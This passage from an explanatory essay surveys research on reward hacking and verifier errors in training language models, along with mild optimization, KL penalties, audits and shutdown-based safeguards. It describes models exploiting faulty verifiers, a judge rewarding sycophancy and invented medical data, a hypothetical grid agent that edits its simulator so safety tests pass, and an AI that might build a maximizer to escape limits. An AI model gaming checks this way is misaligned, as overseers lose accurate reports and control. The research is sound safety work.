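| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

"Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model rewarded for it ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" also tended to accompany wrong answers, but it was rare enough at the start to die out before the model could exploit it. The other two phrases tended to accompany correct answers, so they spread along with correct work until the model earned full rewards whether or not it was right.

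The outcome depends on the starting model as well as the verifier. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the verifier were perfect. But rewarding near misses made it collapse for most tolerances, whereas the main models had only plateaued. It could probably already produce near misses easily, so rewarding them taught it little.

An error also has to be reliable for a model to exploit it. When the verifier accepted "python" answers only half the time, both main models learned almost normally. A trick that works half the time earns less reward than a legitimate method that is right more than half the time.

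Conditional advantage is a better warning than an error rate, but to calculate it a developer must know the true verdicts on a sample of answers and which feature triggers the error.

### One training record, two possible tasks

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya and colleagues prove that the verifier's verdicts can't supply this information, however many a developer collects. Suppose a verifier checks only the last two digits of an answer, and a model sometimes answers 1215 and sometimes 3415. Both answers pass whether the correct one is 1215, as in task A, or 3415, as in task B.

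If we train the same model on each task with the same random draws, the first answers are identical. The verifier gives them identical verdicts, so the first update is identical, and the same is true of every later step. The whole training record, including answers, rewards, gradients and parameters, is therefore the same for both tasks.

Any method that relies only on this record has to make the same change to the model in both tasks. If it makes 3415 rarer without making 1215 rarer, it succeeds in task A, but in task B it makes correct answers rarer and keeps the errors. Let G be the probability of a correct answer and H the probability of an accepted error. The method should lower H without lowering G. Switching tasks swaps G and H, so one update would have to both lower and not lower the same probability.

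The argument also rules out a reliable alarm. A task C, in which both answers count as correct and the verifier makes no mistakes, would also produce the same training record, so an alarm would go off as often in task C as in task A.

This result also holds under regularization. Neither a KL penalty nor a gradient penalty depends on which accepted answers are correct, so each produces the same update in tasks A and B. Moya and colleagues tested the gradient penalty in a small simulation with two groups of accepted answers. Strengthening the penalty changed which group lost probability. This helped if the group that lost probability was wrong and did harm if it was right.

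This limit applies to guarantees that must hold for every task consistent with the verifier. In practice, a developer usually knows something about the task. Anyone who can do the arithmetic can tell whether 1215 or 3415 is correct, and a monitor that checks a model's reasoning for signs of cheating uses knowledge of what cheating looks like. Restraint can also succeed on a particular task, but only if something other than the verdicts favors the correct answers.

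### How the base policy can help

The base policy can be that something. If it rarely produces accepted errors, a model that stays close to it will rarely produce them either. Moya and colleagues show that a KL divergence of K nats can change the probability of an accepted error by at most √(K/2). This bound is loose for rare errors. A tighter one uses the fact that sorting answers into accepted errors and everything else can't increase the divergence. If q is the probability of an accepted error under the base policy and p is its probability after training, then

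p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ K

The table shows the highest p that this allows.

| Accepted errors under the base policy | K = 0.02 | K = 0.5 | K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 16% | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.6% | 22% | 58% |
| 1 in a million | 0.3% | 5% | 18% |

A guarantee of this kind therefore needs both rare errors and a short distance. Reinforcement learning often travels much further than 2 nats.

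The best policy under a KL penalty does better than these worst cases. It reweights the base policy's answers by reward, and the verifier gives correct answers and accepted errors the same reward. *Wrong the Same Way* points out that their ratio on each question therefore stays the same at any penalty strength, whether it was good or bad. If the base policy gives thirty correct answers to a question for each accepted error, so will the trained policy.

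Training without a penalty may not even preserve the ratio. When two answers get the same reward, the more common one tends to gain probability faster, because each update strengthens an answer in proportion to how often the model gives it. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, the verifier initially accepted two thirds of answers. Accuracy rose throughout training when a tenth of those accepted answers were wrong, rose and then fell when three tenths were wrong, and fell from the beginning when half were wrong.

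With half wrong, not training at all would have been best. With three tenths wrong, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the final accuracy, and with a tenth wrong, stopping early would have lowered it. The average reward rose in all three cases, so a developer watching it would not have known whether to stop. Three tenths is not a general threshold, since changing only the features of the rejected answers could make the decline start earlier or remove it.

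Moya and colleagues then tested a language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers. The verifier then accepted 69.5 percent of its answers, and 30.5 percent were correct.

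After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct. If training had preserved the initial ratio of correct to incorrect answers among those the verifier accepted on a typical question, about 44 percent would have been correct once it accepted everything. In theory, a KL penalty could have prevented the fall in accuracy, but most answers would still have been wrong.

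### When a wrong reward does little harm

Many reward errors never cause trouble. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort them by their effect on training, using a simplified model with one prompt and exact updates. An error is usually harmless if the mistaken reward is still below the model's initial average, because training will tend to make that answer rarer anyway. (An exception is the best answer, which the model then won't learn.)

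Errors on answers that the initial policy hardly ever gives are also harmless for a while. Suppose that the proxy and the goal disagree by at most Δ, and only on answers with a total initial probability of no more than

2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T))

where B is the length of the longest feature vector describing an answer. Shang and colleagues prove that, up to time T, training on the proxy and training on the goal give policies that differ by at most ε in the probability of any set of answers.

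The allowed probability falls very quickly as training gets longer. If B is 1, extending a run from T = 1 to T = 2 makes the allowed probability about 22,000 times smaller. The condition is probably much stricter than necessary, but it is a reason to stop early when errors are rare, because a longer run gives them more time to spread. The theorem also assumes rewards between −1 and 1, so it doesn't cover the heavy-tailed case in which one rare answer scores 10,000.

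Some errors even speed up learning. Suppose the best answer deserves a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the rest −1. Suppose also that the model initially gives the mediocre answer far more often than the best one. With these correct rewards, the model first learns to favor the mediocre answer and can then take a very long time to move away from it. Wrongly scoring the mediocre answer −1 avoids this delay. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

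They found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two writing instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier, giving half marks for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only when it followed both taught it both. However, partial marks sometimes worked better.

It is still hard to tell in advance which errors will matter. Shang and colleagues adjusted the standard accuracy score for reward models to ignore mistakes they expected to be harmless. The adjusted score usually predicted a language model's improvement in training better than the standard score did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

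*Wrong the Same Way* studies how training on one question affects the answers to others, which a model with one prompt leaves out. Its experiments trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. The number of accepted wrong answers stayed the same, but the number of problems that shared one varied.

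Before training, about 13 percent of accepted answers were wrong. When the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training reduced this to 2.5 percent and raised accuracy from 44 to 97 percent. When the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, 16 percent of accepted answers were wrong after training, though this varied widely between runs, and accuracy reached only 84 percent. The shared error did much more harm under GRPO, where the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose by 66 percentage points.

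The difference arises because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Suppose the model often answers "00". If this is marked correct on only one problem, training on the others makes the model less likely to give that answer on that problem too. If it is marked correct on every problem, nothing discourages it. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems that shared an error made almost no difference.

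Two forms of restraint had opposite effects on the isolated errors. Small learning steps made these errors rarer in all ten runs, while large steps made them more common in all ten. A strong KL penalty kept the share of wrong answers at its initial level and lowered final accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent, because it preserved the base policy's ratio of correct to wrong answers, which was worse than the ratio training would have reached without the penalty.

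A developer repairing a verifier should therefore start with mistakes that the model repeats across many questions. In another experiment, the researchers removed either the shared wrong answer or an equal number of isolated ones. Removing the shared answer led to 98.7 percent accuracy, while removing the isolated ones led to 90.9 percent. With a larger learning step, the gap grew to 38 points. The model was tiny and its answers were only two digits long, and nobody has yet measured how widely real language models repeat errors across questions.

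### What audits add

An audit checks whether an accepted answer is correct, which the training record doesn't show. In the digit-replacement task, Moya and colleagues used audits to estimate which parameter changes would make accepted errors more likely, then moved the parameters in the opposite direction.

The model uses the same parameters to produce correct answers and accepted errors, so suppressing the errors can suppress correct answers too. To prevent this, the researchers removed the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. If that rate keeps rising as accepted errors become rarer, correct answers must become more common. When the researchers audited only some of the answers, they gave each error they found more weight to account for errors among the answers they hadn't checked.

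When every accepted answer was audited, 97.2 percent of the model's answers were correct after training. When a random quarter were audited, an average of 72 audits per run, 95.2 percent were correct. A plain correction that ignored the acceptance rate improved more slowly at first but did just as well in the end, reaching 98.4 and 96.1 percent, so the audits evidently mattered more than adjusting for the acceptance rate.

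Egashira and colleagues tried something similar by replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. For errors that caused a plateau, using the perfect verifier on one step in ten restored most of the lost accuracy. For the "python" error, one step in ten only slowed the collapse, while one step in two prevented it. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the models learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier.

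Random selection matters in auditing. When Moya and colleagues audited the same fixed set of answers throughout their simulations, accepted errors stayed common if the set was small. Their weighting method also requires every accepted answer to have some chance of being audited. Auditors must be right about the answers they check, as well. If they too look only at the last two digits, they will approve every copied hint, and the correction will be zero.

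## Does mild optimization only buy time?

Unlike an audit, restraint cannot correct a proxy's mistakes. This suggests that when the target is wrong, restraint is useful only for giving people more time to correct it.

### The argument and who makes it

Suppose raising test scores stops helping pupils once schools have changed 30 percent of their timetables to suit the test. If the authority lets schools change 10 percent a year, learning starts to fall after three years, or after six if it allows only 5 percent. The turning point is still 30 percent, so the slower pace only delays the harm to pupils unless someone uses the extra three years to improve the test.

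By contrast, if the limit is on total change, so that no school may ever change more than 20 percent of its timetable, learning never reaches the turning point. The argument therefore holds only if people won't keep such a limit. That is plausible, because scores would still be rising when schools reached it.

Several AI safety researchers accept parts of this argument. *Mild optimization*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that hosted much of MIRI's thinking, describes an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, instead of working on the twentieth decimal place of its score. According to the article, mildness may take pressure off flaws elsewhere in the system, but designers should still fix every flaw they know about, which makes mildness more a backup than a way to buy time.

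Jeremy Gillen, a researcher formerly on a team at MIRI, came closer to the full argument in early 2023. Gillen proposed limiting optimization according to how reliable the proxy is, and hoped to use the resulting AI to help find a more permanent solution to alignment. Gillen has since written that most of these pre-mid-2023 
posts don't represent Gillen's current views on how difficult alignment is.

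Kwa, who co-wrote the proof of catastrophic Goodhart, argued more generally in an online discussion that most metrics work only because people notice when they stop tracking what matters and improve them. If so, people prevent the failure by monitoring and improving the metric, and restraint helps by giving them time to do both.

### Proxies that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) show why a fixed proxy can eventually do great harm. They describe the world as a list of attributes a person cares about. For a site that recommends videos, these might be advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. The proxy includes only some of the attributes, and an AI system keeps changing the world to increase the proxy.

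If this process settles, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. The true value is x + y, neither attribute can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has x and y both at 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If the proxy counts only happiness, optimization ends with x at 4.25 and y at 0, so the total is 4.25. This is worse than a starting point of 3 each, but slightly better than a starting point of 2 each.

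The damage depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall. If beauty could drop to −10, the final total would be −5.7, and if it could drop to −100, the total would be about −96. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can grow without limit in this way if and only if, for every level of utility, the states that reach that level and satisfy the resource constraint form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. This tends to be true when each further increase in an attribute adds less utility, or uses more resources, than the last.

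Neth objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak to guarantee harm because an omitted attribute may have a floor that limits the damage, as in the world that started with 2 of each. It is also too strong because it excludes any utility function with a worst possible value. For example, squeezing x + y onto a scale from 0 to 1 makes the condition fail, even though the ranking of states stays the same and optimizing happiness still leads to the same bad state.

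Neth also points out that the result about omitted attributes concerns the long run and gives no rate. The model therefore supports the claim that a fixed, incomplete proxy can eventually do great harm, but we can't use it to estimate how much time a slower optimizer would gain.

### Two remedies and the role of speed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to hold the omitted attributes fixed, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. If happiness and beauty both start at 2, holding beauty at 2 lets happiness rise to 4, for a total of 6 instead of 4.25. But if happiness starts at 2 and beauty at 4, they already use all the resources, so holding beauty fixed prevents any improvement.

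This remedy is also hard to implement, because the system has to avoid affecting attributes that nobody has listed. Designers could penalize changes to the world in general, but a strong optimizer might find a flaw in whatever measure of change they chose. Arbital recommends combining such a penalty with mild optimization, which would make the system less likely to find the flaw.

The second remedy is to replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the system could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone checks. The only safe choice would be to switch the system off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the proxy. A person can then guarantee an improvement, at least for a while, by choosing a proxy made of the attributes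 that currently add the most value per unit of resources.

With happiness at 2 and beauty at 4, investing in happiness adds more to the total than investing the same amount in beauty. Optimizing a proxy that counts only happiness therefore raises the total at first, from 6 to 6.64, when both attributes stand at 3.32. After that the total falls, reaching 4.25 if nobody intervenes. If happiness rises by 0.1 a week, the overseer has about 13 weeks to change the proxy or stop the system before the total starts to fall, and about 26 weeks at half that speed. The extra time is valuable because someone uses it to change the proxy. The general theorem likewise requires that the system not move too far between updates.

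Combining the remedies works even better. At each update, the person chooses a proxy containing the attributes that add the most and least value per unit of resources, and the system holds everything else fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating this leads to the best possible state. But the person has to know how much every attribute currently matters, including those left out of the proxy because they are too hard to measure. The system also has to let the person change its objective.

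### What each round of fresh labels adds

Developers who train on human preferences can update their proxy by collecting new comparisons and training a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to predict how much this helps. On that curve, one run over a distance d (the square root of the KL divergence) raises the goal score by d(α − β log d). Now split the run into k rounds of length d/k, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

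k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

so the extra rounds add βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 3, one round gives a gain of 2.34 and four rounds give 3.17. Every doubling of the number of rounds adds another 0.42, so the first few extra rounds are the most valuable for their cost.

Fresh labels also move the point where the goal score peaks. With k rounds of labels, the peak is at d = k · exp(α/β − 1), so four rounds put it four times as far away as one round does. A KL penalty or a cap doesn't move the peak and only limits how far toward it the model goes.

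The formula probably overstates the benefit of very short rounds. The gain of 3.17 is already higher than the 3.00 that the model would reach if β were zero and the proxy caused no decline. This happens because the β term adds to the gain when a round is shorter than d = 1. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down below some minimum distance, but they didn't test how short a round can be.

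Small steps can also add up to a large change. By the same formula, four rounds of d = 3 with relabeling between them raise the goal score by 9.4, while a single run of d = 12 raises it by only 6.0. But a limit of 3 per round does not limit the model's total distance from where it started. Resetting the reference policy without collecting new labels weakens the limit in the same way and leaves the reward model's errors uncorrected.

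New labels don't reduce the selection of noise, and they can still misrepresent what people want. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. If the same people judge the next round from the same camera angle, they will again reward that appearance. The formula then predicts how much better the hand will look to them rather than how often it will hold the ball.

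### Looking for errors in the right place

Restraint may also make errors harder to find. Suppose a chatbot gives 50,000 answers a week and its developer checks 50 of them at random. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, the developer will find the first one after about 20 weeks on average, by which time users will have received about 1,000 harmful answers. If restraint makes harmful answers ten times rarer, finding one will take ten times as long, about 200 weeks, and users will again have received about 1,000 by then.

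A developer can do better by choosing which answers experts check. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) considers a case where a surrogate, such as a language model judge, can score every answer, but experts can label only a few. The developer uses the expert labels to correct the judge before training the model on its scores. If experts label ordinary answers from the current model, they tend to miss the rare ones that the judge overrates, and training then makes those answers common.

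Dandapanthula and colleagues measure how much worse the trained model is than one trained on the true reward, counting the KL penalty in both cases. They prove that this loss is at most

½ · (optimization pressure) · (coverage factor) · (variance of the judge's remaining error)

Optimization pressure is the inverse of the KL penalty's strength. Training on any reward between the corrected judge and the truth could make some answers more common than they were in the labeling sample. The coverage factor is the largest such increase for any answer, expressed as a ratio. The variance is also measured over the labeling sample. A stronger penalty lowers the bound, and so does a sample that includes the answers training is likely to favor.

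They call the best such sample the envelope. To find it, they consider every reward function within a set distance of the judge's scores. They then give each answer the highest probability it could get from training on any one of these functions. In practice, before training the final model, the developer trains another model against the uncorrected judge and samples from it, with extra weight on its rarer answers, to learn which of the judge's flaws matter.

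They tested this on two tasks. In the first, a user stated a wrong belief about a trivia question, and the judge rewarded the model for agreeing. In the second, a model wrote medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, so the model could earn more reward by inventing vital signs such as blood pressure. The table compares the untrained models with models trained against judges corrected using each kind of sample.

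| Measure | Before training | Ordinary samples | Envelope samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 3.1% | over 33% | 2.1% |
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality of notes, from 0 to 1 | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |

The trivia judge received 256 labels and the medical judge eight. Training against the uncorrected trivia judge gave 37.7 percent wrong answers, so the ordinary labels helped very little. Within each comparison, the number of labels and the strength of optimization were the same, so the difference came from which answers the developer labeled.

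For the medical notes, envelope samples mainly prevented harm, since quality barely rose above its starting level. A stronger language model stood in for physicians, so any mistakes it shared with the judge would have gone unnoticed. The theory also assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's scores, which a developer usually can't check.

### Can restraint be permanent?

Restraint does more than buy time when a modest gain is enough. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve showed that stopping well before the peak can capture most of the available benefit, and a developer satisfied with that can stop for good. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule also prevents performance on the goal from falling as long as its bound on the proxy's error holds.

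*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about much more capable systems. They study agents whose fixed reward depends only on outcomes. They define catastrophe as an expected result below a threshold set between the result of acting without any knowledge and the much worse result of skilfully pursuing an arbitrary goal. Under their assumptions, a fully capable agent avoids catastrophe only if its reward function contains at least D/p bits of information about what the designer wants. Here p is the highest average probability with which the agent could bring about any particular outcome, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

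The requirement can be less demanding than it sounds. If the best outcome is worth 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the term for pursuing an arbitrary goal is 0.01, then D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the reward function needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be prohibitive because specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions of alternatives in case some are out of reach. They also assume that knowing the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the others. Human preferences are probably more regular than that.

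Marklund and colleagues' second result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, supports restraint. However little information the designer can provide, some combination of reward function and KL penalty strength gives a better expected result than acting without knowledge, provided that the policies that look best in advance aren't all equally good in reality. The restraint doesn't have to be temporary. But the result only shows that a suitable combination exists, not how large the gain is or how to find the right strength. They also stress that restraint limits the value an AI can produce, and they leave open when continual updates to the objective would prevent catastrophe.

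Restraint can make an AI less capable, which gives developers a reason to drop it. Gillen conceded in 2023 that people would be tempted to bypass limits on optimization for this reason. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models had dropped one such limit, the KL penalty, by 2026, partly to allow more exploration. The practice hasn't disappeared, though, since Dandapanthula and colleagues still describe preference training as maximizing a reward under a KL penalty.

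Dropping a KL penalty can be reasonable if the developer keeps another form of restraint. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did no more than early stopping, and left it out of all their other experiments. Their training method still limited how far each update could move the policy, which slowed its drift from the starting point. But if a penalty was delaying the effects of an error, removing it ends the delay.

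An advanced AI might also remove the restraint. Suppose it will accept any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of painting a car pink. Building a second AI that maximizes this chance would qualify, and might take little effort. Arbital identifies this problem as the main unsolved part of mild optimization. A quantilizer may be less likely to build a maximizer, because it avoids narrowing the range of outcomes too far, but it has other drawbacks.

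### What makes the extra time useful

Extra time doesn't help if the only measurements available share the proxy's error. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent raises the limits at which equipment shuts down, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The reported figures improve while the risk of a disastrous blackout grows. A slower agent would give the operators more months of reassuring figures. But an engineer who compared the new limits with what the equipment can safely withstand could find the problem within a day.

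The error also has to become visible early enough. In the example of happiness and beauty, the total starts to fall after 13 weeks, or after 26 at half the speed. An overseer who reviews the results once a year will miss the turning point in both cases, and beauty will have fallen to zero by the time of the review. If it can't be restored, halving the speed only gains a few better months. A quarterly review would catch the slower system at its peak or before. The useful amount of restraint therefore depends on how long it takes to notice a problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision.

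Someone must then be willing to stop. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (Gillen, 2025) suggests building this willingness into the AI's goal. The designer describes the goal in several overlapping ways and keeps some of the descriptions out of the optimization, much as a researcher holds back data to detect overfitting. For example, if an AI plans how to get hot coffee onto a desk within five minutes, the designer checks that the plan involves no loud noises, unusual spending or change in the number of people in the house. A plan that fails any of these checks probably exploits a gap in the description the AI optimized.

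A planner that knows about the checks might try to overcome them. Gillen therefore proposes giving the AI the goal of pursuing the task if the description passes the test and shutting down otherwise. Shutting down would have the higher value, so an AI that managed to rig the test would make the description fail. Gillen acknowledges that specifying such a goal for an advanced AI could be very difficult.

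Even a reliable shutdown helps only if people respond to it well. One commenter on the proposal compared it to good conservative engineering, provided that the designers start over when a check fails. If they instead keep adjusting the goal until the plan passes, they are training on the held-back checks, which then become part of the proxy.
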